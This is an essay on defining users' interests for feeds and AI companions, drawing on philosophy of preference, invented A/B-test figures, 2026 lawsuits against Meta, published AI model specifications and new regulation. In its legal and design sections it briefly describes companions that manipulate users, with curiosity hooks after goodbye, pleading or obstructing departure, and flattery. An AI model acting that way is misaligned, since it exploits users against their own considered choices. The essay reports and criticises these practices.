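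The widower's case is different. He talks to an AI companion every evening and endorses the habit, but his loneliness score hasn't fallen. Suppose perfect measurement shows that, without the companion, he would have joined a choir out of boredom and his loneliness would have dropped from 7 to 5. The charity tells him this, and he believes it but would still rather keep his evenings as they are, because he is tired, has made enough new friends for one lifetime and likes the conversation. Nobody is making money from him or withholding anything, and no software is pushing him. A researcher who goes by loneliness scores will say the choir would be better for him, while one who goes by his considered judgement will say the companion is. They already agree on the facts, so more data won't settle their disagreement.

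### The puzzle of the cancelled subscription

People who build recommender systems meet a similar difficulty. A subscriber tells a video service that she wants uplifting documentaries, then spends her evenings watching crime series. When the service follows what subscribers like her say and recommends documentaries, more of them cancel. It would be odd to conclude that they really wanted no subscription, and it remains unclear whether their stated preference or their viewing reflected what they wanted.

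One answer favours the company. A subscription service earns money when people keep paying, however many hours they watch, so it has a reason to give them whatever they think is worth the price. It serves them badly only if their spending doesn't match what they want. But whether it matches is what the puzzle asks. People may cancel for several reasons, and the company could look for signs of each:

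| Why they cancelled | What the company would find |
|---|---|
| The documentaries were dull | Fewer people cancel once it picks better ones |
| They wanted a documentary now and then, and crime series on most nights | Fewer people cancel when it offers a mixture |
| They had described the viewer they would like to be | They join a rival with crime series and are still glad of it months later |
| Crime series were a habit that kept them paying | They do without, and are glad of that months later |

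The company could learn a good deal by following up everyone in an A/B test, including those who left. Say that 50 out of 1,000 people cancel when it ranks by past viewing, and 80 out of 1,000 when it ranks by stated preference. Three months later, 600 people in the first group and 660 in the second are content with how they spend their evenings. The company can compare the groups without identifying the 30 people whom the documentaries drove away. Ranking by stated preference lost more subscribers but left more people content, so here retention was the misleading measure. If the contentment figures had been reversed, it would have been wiser to distrust what people said they wanted.

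In some cases even this wouldn't give an answer. A woman may sincerely want to be someone who watches documentaries and also sincerely enjoy a show about a murder after a long day. She could join the rival service, enjoy it, and still wish she had other tastes. Asking which preference is real assumes that one of them is a mistake, and philosophers and economists have disagreed for decades about whether that is so.

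### Desires a person would rather not have

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. He uses the term "second-order volition" for a person's desire that a particular one of her desires be the one that moves her to act.

Frankfurt's examples are drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, but the craving is too strong. Another has cravings and perhaps some contrary desires, but doesn't care which he acts on. A third is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. All three take the drug, so a log of their behaviour would look the same. Frankfurt holds that the unwilling addict has made the desire to abstain more truly his own, and that the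 craving moves him against his will.

Seventy minutes in, the woman with the video app could resemble any of the three. If she keeps tapping while wishing her desire to stop were stronger, the company can't defend the session by saying she did what she wanted. The widower is closer to the contented addict, though he isn't addicted, because he wants the conversation and is glad that he wants it.

Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, and his distinction doesn't settle what is good for anybody. A man who wishes he could stop resting on Sundays acts against his own will whenever he naps, but the nap may do him a lot of good. The philosopher Gary Watson objected more generally in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, which leaves unexplained why it should have authority over the one below. If it needs support from a third-order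 desire, that desire needs support too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires, after which no further question arises about the higher levels. Watson thinks this is arbitrary because it doesn't explain why the commitment should carry weight.

The objection matters in practice because people can take on second-order desires from others. A teenager in a strict religious home might like watching videos by gay couples and wish, out of shame, that he didn't. A feed that followed his second-order desire would hide the videos. Many people would say his first-order desire was the better guide to his interest, and he might agree at twenty-five.

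### An adviser with all the facts

Peter Railton's account can explain why the teenager's wish should carry less weight. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he proposes that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. *Moral Realism*, published the same year, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids.

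The informed Lonnie knows all about dehydration and has no use for a leaflet on it, but he would want the ignorant Lonnie to read one. Asking what he wants for the ignorant Lonnie is better than asking what a person would choose if he knew everything, because someone who knew everything would no longer have many of the actual person's needs. This approach also handles the regretted advice, because a version of the man who knew about his girlfriend's misunderstanding would want him to ask her before sending anything.

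The theory is less helpful with the widower. His adviser would know firsthand what it was like to go to choir practice, to make a friend at 78, and to go home to a quiet flat. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could hold so many lives in mind and compare them fairly. To know a life fully, the adviser might have to live it, and living one life changes how the next one seems. An adviser who had sampled the choir first might rank the options differently from one who had sampled the companion first, and the theory gives no way to choose between the two rankings.

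A company can't consult Railton's adviser in any case. It can ask the woman the next morning, but she is a poor substitute. By breakfast she knows vividly how tired she is but no longer vividly remembers what was so funny at eleven o'clock, and the adviser would need to know both.

### Whether there is a true preference underneath

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the search for a hidden, consistent set of preferences, a common practice in behavioural economics. Experiments show that people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as which dish comes first in a cafeteria. Economists who still want to use preferences to measure welfare treat the inconsistencies as errors and try to work out what people would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this purifying preferences.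 They say it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

One test of the idea that people have a consistent inner agent is to imagine someone with ordinary human feelings and unlimited powers of reasoning. He chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. He knows that the display affects him, but when the cake is in front, he feels like cake, and no rule of logic requires him to feel otherwise. Removing errors of reasoning therefore doesn't give him a single preference between cake and fruit. If economists still call his choice a mistake, they are assuming the consistent inner agent that they were supposed to discover.

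The criticism applies to much of the work on feeds, including the session model of Kleinberg and colleagues, which gives priority to the far-sighted self's preferences. If the woman knows at minute seventy what time it is and how she will feel in the morning, it is hard to say what error she makes by watching another clip. Sugden argues in a later book, *The Community of Advantage* (2018), that people have reason to value the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent over time. On that view, a company serves the woman by keeping a wide range of options open to her, including leaving.

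One reply is that people seek help against their own impulses. Participants in the American smartphone experiment, for example, used a tool to set limits on their own apps, so they wanted to prevent at least some of their future choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden can accept this, because setting a limit is also a choice, and a company that offers the tool adds to people's opportunities. They object to a third party who overrides a choice and claims to be carrying out the person's hidden wishes. An engineer who removes autoplay for everyone "because users don't really want it" makes that kind of claim, and would do better to admit that he is relying on his own judgement about what is good for them.

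### Why the later, calmer self should decide

Putting the woman's answer in the morning ahead of her behaviour the evening before requires a reason. The simplest is that she knows more by morning. That is often true, but it applies only when a new fact changed her mind. She could have predicted, and perhaps did, that ninety minutes of videos would leave her tired.

Her judgement at seven in the morning is not neutral either, even though she is no longer under temptation. She may feel guilty, or want to seem disciplined to whoever is asking. She is also tired by then and has already had the fun, so the tiredness is more vivid to her than the fun, the reverse of how it was at eleven the night before.

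A better defence of the morning answer draws on Parfit's global preferences. In the morning she can consider the evening as a whole and compare it with other ways of spending it, which is hard to do while she is only deciding whether to watch another thirty seconds. This is a good reason to trust her morning answer about how long she watched, but a weaker reason to trust it about everything, because some things are worth most to people who don't step back to assess them. Many readers fondly remember staying up until two in the morning with a novel, even though they too were tired the next day.

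These arguments suggest that the weight given to the later judgement should depend on its reasons, not on how late or calm it is. A company could test whether a new fact causes the regret by supplying that fact earlier. Imagine 100 viewers who often regret long sessions. Thirty minutes into a session, the app shows each of them what they said on previous mornings. Sixty stop watching, while forty read it, believe it and carry on. The sixty had lost sight of something that mattered to them at the time, so acting on their morning judgement is easy to justify. The forty have the information but weigh it differently at night than they will in the morning. Some of them may be unable to stop, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, so the app should also ask whether they want to. For the rest, there may be no fact about which judgement is right, so a company that acts on the morning one is taking a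 position.

### Whether preferences are the right target

All of these views are attempts to identify the preferences that count. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences of any kind are a good enough target for AI. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, often on the spot. A ranking of options records the result but not the reasons. "I prefer A to B" is the same data point whether someone prefers A because it is kind, quick or first on the list, so an assistant that has only the ranking can't tell which new cases the preference should extend to.

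They also doubt that people have a complete ranking. The widower may be unable to rank his quiet evenings against the chance of new friends, which is different from finding them equally good. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as a free lift to choir practice, should make him prefer it. If the lift leaves him as undecided as before, he has no exact rate at which he would trade one for the other. A company that forces his answers onto a single scale will still get a number, but it will have made up the rate itself.

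Their alternative is to hold an AI system to standards that suit its social role, agreed among the people it affects. Professions already have standards of this kind. Patients' ratings matter to a doctor, but a doctor who prescribes whatever gets the best ratings is a bad doctor, and we can judge that without a complete theory of the patient's good. The approach works well for assistants whose role resembles an existing job. Someone who asks for help with a quarrel could expect the assistant to do what a sensible friend or counsellor would, including asking about the other person's side.

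It works less well for companions, because nobody has settled what the role is. A companion that is like a friend should probably nudge the widower towards the choir, but one that is like a radio programme would be irritating if it did so every evening. So the disagreement about his interest becomes a disagreement about the role. Even so, people may agree more easily on some rules, such as not pretending to suffer when he says goodnight, than on what makes his life go well.

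### Evidence of a commercial motive

These philosophical questions matter little if a company knowingly harms people for money, but earning money from engagement doesn't prove that motive. A well-meaning company can make the same mistakes, as the session model showed. Kleinberg and colleagues add that even if profit is a large part of the problem, regulators need a model of user behaviour to tell which practices to regulate. Lerman likewise describes the gap as "functional, not intended". On her account, nobody at the company has to choose to show teenagers idealised bodies. Software trained on engagement can end up doing so because envy makes teenagers linger, and each extra second trains it to show more.

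Evidence of a commercial motive would have to show that a company knew another design was better for its users but kept the existing one because it made more money. Some relevant evidence came out in American courts in 2026, nearly all of it about children and teenagers.

The first of the Los Angeles test cases concerned a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the jury found both companies negligent in design, and found that they knew their design was dangerous and failed to warn of it. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with 70% to come from Meta, according to *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (KIOS, 2026). Companies can be careless for many reasons, so the negligence finding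 alone is weak evidence of motive. The punitive award is stronger evidence because it rests on a finding of malice, oppression or fraud, for which California law requires clear and convincing evidence.

The jury also saw internal Meta documents, some of which The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes. According to one, the way to win teenagers was to recruit them before their teens. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although the minimum age was 13. If retention were the measure of a user's interest, these returns would count as evidence that Instagram was serving those children very well.

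In New Mexico, a judge ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draws on several internal presentations:

- One from May 2020 had a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent.
- One from August 2022, on late-night use, put the share of teenage Instagram users with behaviour associated with problematic use at 18.3% over a week. For 7.4%, late-night use was probably displacing sleep.
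- One from June 2023 reported that younger users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives.

An expert witness also testified that people inside Meta regarded autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "dark patterns and addictive-like designs".

These documents make it hard to blame the gap on poor measurement alone. By August 2022, someone at Meta had estimated how many teenagers were losing sleep. A charity with the same estimate would presumably have stopped sending them notifications at night, so much of this gap would close at the first step of the thought experiment. The evidence of motive is still indirect. An engineer could have drawn the notification diagram to argue for sending fewer notifications. The best proof would be a record of a meeting where managers rejected a staff proposal because a test showed that it reduced engagement, even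 though it helped users. The presentations show only that people at Meta knew about the problem and were interested in growth. Lawyers had also selected the presentations from a large company's files, though Meta was able to respond with its own evidence.

The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) quotes the judge's summary that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. A company could have that purpose without intending harm, for instance because it sincerely equated engagement with users' interests. But Meta's researchers had told it about the harm, which counts against that innocent reading.

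The rulings are weaker evidence of how much harm the design did. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* quotes the court's finding that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among teenagers in New Mexico. The court relied partly on clinicians' testimony and on trends, such as a 16% rise between 2013 and 2023 in persistent sadness or hopelessness among the state's older school pupils. Trends can't separate the effect of social media from that of everything else that changed in those years. Meta said after the Los Angeles verdict that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", but IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that other causes didn't relieve Meta of responsibility for its share. A judge can hold a company responsible without knowing how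 large its effect was, but an engineer choosing between two designs needs to know that most. Part of the New Mexico case also concerned adults who prey on children, which is a grave harm but a different one from a feed that serves its user badly.

Several of these outcomes are provisional. A judge refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July, as the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico ruling too. Other cases ended in settlements:

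- In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, which ended a trial over claims from 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).
- At the end of October, Meta settled with the remaining plaintiff who was suing it in the second Los Angeles test case, as The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports.
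- On 2 November, Snap, the last defendant in that case, settled during the trial, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

The next test trials are due to begin in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features*. A settlement shows what a company will pay to avoid the risk of a verdict, and companies sometimes pay to settle weak claims as well as strong ones. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports the largest penalty of the year, but that was a separate case about what Meta told users about privacy and harmful content, and it has no bearing on addictive design.

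Profit may matter most in deciding which mistakes a company corrects. Misleading thumbnails led people to abandon videos, so YouTube had a business reason to stop rewarding clicks. Night-time notifications bring in extra sessions, so a company has less reason to investigate them and more reason to doubt a researcher who does. If this is right, the errors that remain in a mature product will mostly be ones that make money, even if they all began as honest mistakes. There are exceptions. Facebook expected its 2018 change to reduce the time people spent on the site, and its two-year experiment with quality scores suggests that a better feed can eventually be more profitable too.

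### Whether disagreement excuses a company

Companies can't dismiss every claim that their products work against people's interests by saying that those interests are contested. The disagreement doesn't extend to most of what critics complain about. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all condemn a misleading thumbnail, or a notification that needlessly wakes a fourteen-year-old.

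The New Mexico jury could estimate how many young users were affected without deciding whether pleasure, desire or friendship makes a life go well. It was instructed to count the people under 18 who had used Meta's platforms because they weren't properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would not have used them if they had been. This test is a small piece of Railton's theory, restricted to one kind of information. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The count can only be a rough estimate, because nobody can observe what those teenagers would have done if properly informed.

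The judge's remedies also rested on modest philosophical claims. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* lists monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications and safeguards for chatbots, all for five years. The judge didn't order Meta to change its recommendation algorithm, a decision the Los Angeles Times attributes to free-speech law and the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The monthly limits are the most open to dispute, because they override the wishes of some teenagers who know the risks and want to keep using the platforms.

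Doubt about users' interests also gives a company no reason to prefer watch time. In the hypothetical autoplay test, the version with autoplay won only on viewing time. To defend autoplay as good for users, the company would have to hold that their good is the sum of whatever they choose from moment to moment. That theory implies that Parfit's patient is better off addicted to a drug he has to inject every day, and few executives believe it about their own children. A company that was truly unsure would give some weight to each measure, and it would be suspicious if it always resolved its doubts in favour of the most profitable one.

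The defence is much stronger in the widower's case. Critics can misuse the language of interests too, by calling any habit they wouldn't choose for themselves a harm. The evidence from the trials doesn't easily apply to him, because it concerns minors, whose choices the law already restricts in many ways, and features that some of them struggled to resist. He is 78, he has thought about stopping, and he can give his reasons. A company that provides his evening conversation can honestly say that reasonable people disagree about whether the conversation is good for him, as long as the company would also tell him about the choir.

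## Choosing a definition and deciding who may choose it

The widower can speak for himself, but the company that makes his companion designs it for many people and will never ask most of them what they want. The company must decide how long the companion keeps talking, whether it ever mentions the choir, and which of several versions to launch. Engagement, stated satisfaction and wellbeing may each favour a different version, so the company needs a rule for combining them.

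### Three companion designs

Suppose a company tests three designs on randomly chosen groups. The figures are invented. Satisfaction is an average rating out of 100, and the last column shows the change in a wellbeing score after three months, in standard deviations, compared with people who had no companion.

| Design | Minutes a day | Satisfaction | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 82 | −0.04 |
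| B | 45 | 85 | 0.00 |
| C | 25 | 74 | +0.05 |

Minutes, ratings and standard deviations can't simply be added together. A common solution is to rescale each measure so that the worst design gets 0 and the best gets 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

B's 45 minutes become (45 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 0.57. The company then multiplies each scaled value by a weight and adds the results.

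| Weights for engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 | B |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 | C |

The test results are the same in every row, so the weights alone determine which design counts as best for the user. These weights are the company's definition of her interest, even if its mission statement gives a different one.

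Even equal weights set an exchange rate between engagement and wellbeing. Engagement varies by 35 minutes across the designs and wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, so equal weights make a wellbeing gain of 0.01 standard deviations worth about 4 minutes of daily use. The weights that pick A make the same gain worth 1.3 minutes, and those that pick C make it worth nearly 12. A manager may have no opinion about a weight of 0.2 but a firm one about how many minutes a wellbeing gain is worth. She may also ask why minutes are included. If they matter only because they bring in money, they belong in the company's accounts and not in its definition of the user's interest. Without them, B scores highest until wellbeing has about 64% of the weight.

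The rescaling can also change the winner for no good reason. Suppose an engineer adds a design D that nobody would launch, with 40 minutes, a rating of 78 and a wellbeing change of −0.10. D stretches the wellbeing scale, which shrinks the rescaled gap between B and C. With the same weights that previously made C the winner, B now wins by 0.71 to 0.60. A company can avoid this by deciding, before it sees the results, how much of one measure it would trade for another in their original units.

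Another kind of rule sets a limit instead of weighing one measure against another. The company could choose the design with the highest satisfaction, provided that wellbeing doesn't fall. This excludes A and picks B over C. (Satisfaction alone would also have picked B, but the limit would have changed the choice if A had been rated 88.) The company no longer has to say how many minutes a little wellbeing is worth, but the rule ignores the good that C does because it gives no credit for improving wellbeing. A company that sells companions as a remedy for loneliness should probably instead choose the design with the best wellbeing result among those that users rate above 70, which is C.

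The words "doesn't fall" need a baseline. If the company already sells A and uses it as the baseline, all three designs pass, including A. The rule also needs a standard of proof. Distinguishing A from B reliably would take about 9,800 people in each group. If the rule blocks only designs with a statistically significant harm, A will pass a trial with 100 people in each group about 95% of the time, so a company could pass by running small trials. Companies should instead have to show that any harm is probably below a stated limit.

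Averages are a further problem for either kind of rule, because B's 0.00 could hide serious harm to a few users.

### Leaving the choice to users

The company could offer all three designs and let each person pick. Somebody who wants long evenings of conversation could choose A, and the company wouldn't have to defend one set of weights for everyone. But the company would still be choosing for nearly everyone when it set the default, because people seldom change settings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* summarises a workshop the non-profit held in 2020, where people who ran recommender systems said that only 1% or 2% of their users adjusted a control. The figure is old and based only on what they said, but the true share would have to be more than 25 times as high before most users were choosing for themselves.

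Low use of a control doesn't show that people like the default. Partnership on AI points out that users often can't tell what a button such as "see less often" will do, and suggests showing them how their feed would change. Even a popular control may be useless. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) reports that users appreciated controls that didn't work. A company should therefore judge a control by what it changes and by whether people later prefer the result.

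Workshop participants also discussed letting other organisations supply feeds on the same platform. Someone who trusts the BBC, or a particular doctor on health, could pick their feed and leave the details to them. This is easier than deciding how much a comment should count relative to a minute of viewing, though people would still have to choose to switch.

Goals set in advance let users choose a standard without adjusting the ranking. The woman with the video app could tell it once that she wants half an hour on weeknights. The effect then depends largely on how easily she can lift the limit when the half hour is up. If she can remove it with one tap, she will be deciding on impulse again, but if she can't remove it at all, she can't make an exception on the night her sister appears in a programme. One compromise is to apply stricter limits at once and looser ones from the next day, with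 a few exceptions each month. The company would then be favouring her plans over her impulses. She would make those plans herself, but the company would still influence them, because users will set longer limits if the screen suggests two hours than if it suggests thirty minutes.

For chat assistants, Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode, which users opt into, that the provider trains and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. Users would also tell the assistant which role to play:

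- A concierge does what the user asks.
- A collaborator thinks the problem through with the user.
- A coach challenges the user when it matters.

If the man whose girlfriend missed the office party had chosen a concierge, it would have tidied up his angry message. A collaborator might have asked what he hoped she would reply. A coach might have advised him to wait and reminded him that he had said he wanted the relationship to last. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to give a brief reason whenever it pushes back, based on the evidence or the user's own goals. The user should be able to overrule it or change its role. They also want the system to look for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or signs of lost sleep. It could then slow down, tell the user what it had noticed and ask whether they wanted a different mode.

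Such a mode is hard to train because the developer needs feedback long before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Of the signals Anderson and colleagues describe, the easiest to collect is a score for single replies, based on habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. The hardest is a comparison of whole conversations by their results, such as how much people regretted them. An easier substitute for that comparison is a model that predicts the result from an unfinished conversation, so that the developer can reward changes in the prediction.

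Suppose this model estimates a 50% chance that the man will be glad of the advice in a month. The estimate falls to 40% when the assistant tells him he is right to be angry, then rises to 70% when it asks whether his girlfriend knew that partners were invited. The two replies receive rewards of −0.1 and +0.3, which add up to 0.2, the difference between the last estimate and the first. The assistant therefore gets no extra reward for soothing him first if the final estimate is the same. But the developer still has to decide whether being glad in a month is the right target, and collect enough answers to make the estimates accurate.

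More seriously, the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one. The man was angry and wanted help with his message, so he would probably have picked the concierge. Anderson and colleagues don't ask providers to replace the ordinary mode, so anyone who never switches keeps the present definition. They concede that follow-up questions raise privacy concerns, and want the questions to be optional and few. Monitoring for distress raises similar concerns because the provider has to analyse people's sleep and relationships.

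A provider could also easily overrate the mode, because people who opt in may already be keen to change and would have improved anyway. A fair test would give the mode to a random half of the people who ask for it, make the rest wait three months, and compare the two groups before the second one starts.

### What companies have written down

Most people keep the default, so a company's aims matter more than the settings it offers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is a post about the product. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. The table compares the wording of all three, using the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*.

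| Text | On engagement | On reliance | On wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model must not pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" | No relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" | The model may push back if a request "runs counter to the user’s best interests" |
| OpenAI's post on ChatGPT | Success is not "time spent or clicks" | Daily, weekly or monthly returns show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to" | Users should leave "having done what you came for" |
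| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should be engaging only as "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is | Acceptable if it is reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection" | Claude should give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" |

In its post on ChatGPT, OpenAI defines the user's interest by whether she finished her task, and uses retention as supporting evidence. It adds that people ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe. That description fits both a programmer who returns because her code worked and a man who returns every night because he can no longer settle a worry without asking ChatGPT.

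The Model Spec relies mainly on what the user asks for, as a theory of actual desire would. OpenAI wants the model to respect the user's final decision even after the model has objected. But the model should also assume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that people have "a weak preference towards self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth". This reads like an objective list, offered as a guess about what people want. The rule about relationships is even closer to an objective list, because neither users nor the developers of other apps can override it.

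Anthropic judges a person's reliance on Claude by whether they would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution also has an objective element, since Anthropic wants Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life and to avoid flattery and fostering isolation, among other things. In the same passage, though, Anthropic hopes that people will leave their conversations "feeling better off", which is a form of stated satisfaction that a flattering answer can produce.

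The widower has thought about his evening conversations and endorses them, so his reliance passes Anthropic's test, although Anthropic would still want Claude to show that it cared about his having other support. OpenAI's wording gives his own judgment less weight. Without the companion he would have joined a choir out of boredom, so the companion has arguably weakened his desire for human company. Read literally, the Model Spec doesn't permit such a relationship, even if he would choose it.

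The companies' commitments on engagement depend mostly on how they are qualified. OpenAI's 2025 list of forbidden goals, which isn't meant to be complete, mentions revenue but not time spent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same rule as a commitment to optimise for user benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic tells Claude to avoid fostering "excessive engagement" where this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Neither phrase comes with a measurement, so both commitments allow design A if the company believes that the sixty minutes are good for people, and count against it if the company believes they are bad.

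Outsiders can check some of the companies' promises. In one of OpenAI's examples, a free-plan user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. Anyone can ask ChatGPT the same question. OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios covering the Model Spec. It says its newer models comply better, but the comparison somewhat favours them because it applies later rules to older models.

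These tests cover only what the model writes. OpenAI says its Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and leaves out the details of training. A model could recommend the free plan every time, yet the company could have chosen it over other candidates because its users were the most likely to subscribe. It could also give a lonely user a faultless answer after a notification had brought her back for the fourth time that day. Anthropic acknowledges its own stake, calling Claude central to its commercial success and that success central to its mission. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as described. The GPT-4o rollback showed that the decision to launch a model can depend on A/B results that no published principle mentions.

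### What the law protects

Laws can bind companies that would never write such a document. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The Act also bans interfaces that manipulate people or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. These provisions rest on the idea that a person's interest lies in what she would choose freely and with the facts, which is close to an informed-desire theory. But choosing a feed without profiling gives her limited help, because it can still rank videos by how long other people watched them and so may substitute their engagement for her own.

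The largest platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, so reflective wellbeing limits what else they can pursue. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. It criticised the company for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. A company that defined the user's interest by engagement would count the same figures as success. TikTok could contest the finding before any final ruling.

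The EU's AI Act, which also applies to chatbots, bans manipulative techniques that lead a person into a decision she would not otherwise have made, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The curiosity hook that kept people chatting for another 80 seconds after they said goodbye would probably not do enough harm on any single evening to meet that threshold, even if it worked every evening for a year.

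California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours of continuous use, so a child who talked to design A for an hour every day would never see a reminder. People injured by a violation can sue. The law protects users from deception and a few grave harms, but it adopts none of the three definitions and otherwise leaves companies free to maximise what they like. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have restricted reward tactics that encourage excessive engagement.

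China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft, which the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, went much further than California's law. It barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence, and it barred companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Providers also had to remind people to take a break after two hours, assess how dependent they had become, and have a human take over when someone threatened suicide. The draft treats human relationships as good for people whether or not they agree, as objective-list theories do. The ban on obstructing users would cover a companion that grabs the user's arm when she says goodbye. The duty to assess dependence is more troubling, because a company can do so only by analysing people's emotions, and some users talk to a companion because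 they don't want anyone to do that.

### Paternalism, children and people in crisis

Launching only C because it has the best wellbeing score is paternalistic, since it takes A away from adults who like it and may have good reasons. Launching only A isn't neutral either, because it takes C away from people who would prefer shorter conversations. A company that offers both still has to pick a default, but it overrides nobody as long as people know about the alternative and can switch easily. Anderson and colleagues admit that some paternalism remains even then, because defaults and labels steer people, and they think outsiders should audit those choices too.

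Many useful rules involve no paternalism. A woman who has said goodnight has already made her choice, and a ban on pleading with her protects it. Telling the widower about the choir isn't paternalistic either, since he can ignore the information. The objection is serious when a rule stops an informed adult from having something he still wants after thinking it over. Participants in the workshop on AI companions that Linthicum reports on disagreed about such cases, including how far to restrict erotic role-play for adults and how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster. They included people from AI companies, universities and civil society, so a company that decides these questions for its users can't claim to be applying an expert consensus.

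Children have a weaker claim to make such choices for themselves, and both companies and legislators treat them differently from adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. These principles only help if the company knows which users are children. The workshop report favours checking age once on the device rather than in every app, but says that no trusted third-party system exists to do this at scale.

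Software that guesses users' ages from their behaviour will wrongly place some adults under the stricter rules for minors. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and that the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will identify 95 of the minors and miss five, but it will also treat 45 adults as minors. Almost a third of the people under the stricter rules would then be adults, who would need a quick way to prove their age. How strict the rules should be therefore depends partly on how many adults they will wrongly cover.

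People in crisis are hard to protect with any rule that relies on averages or choice. If one user in 1,000 is in crisis and a design lowers those users' wellbeing by a full standard deviation, the overall average falls by 0.001 standard deviations, which no ordinary trial would detect. A person in crisis may rate a companion highly for agreeing that nobody else understands her, and she is unlikely to open a settings menu. Asking her a month later whether the conversation was worth it may be too late. The company therefore needs a separate requirement for crises that no gain in minutes or ratings can outweigh, and it has to test whether a design meets that requirement using conversations written for the purpose.

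The case for law is weakest for the widower and strongest here and for deception and manipulation, where people of almost any philosophical view can agree on the harm and a company that acts alone may lose business to competitors. In the cases between, the company will usually set the default because somebody must, and users can reasonably expect to know what it chose and to be able to leave it.

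### What a company should disclose

Users, regulators and rival companies can judge a default only if they know what it optimises. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers disclose this for every mode and publish summaries showing whether each update has made the assistant more affirming or more withholding in the same situations. Partnership on AI describes the engineering standard IEEE 7010, under which a company measures users' wellbeing before and after a change and compares the result with that of non-users. Random assignment would be better where possible.

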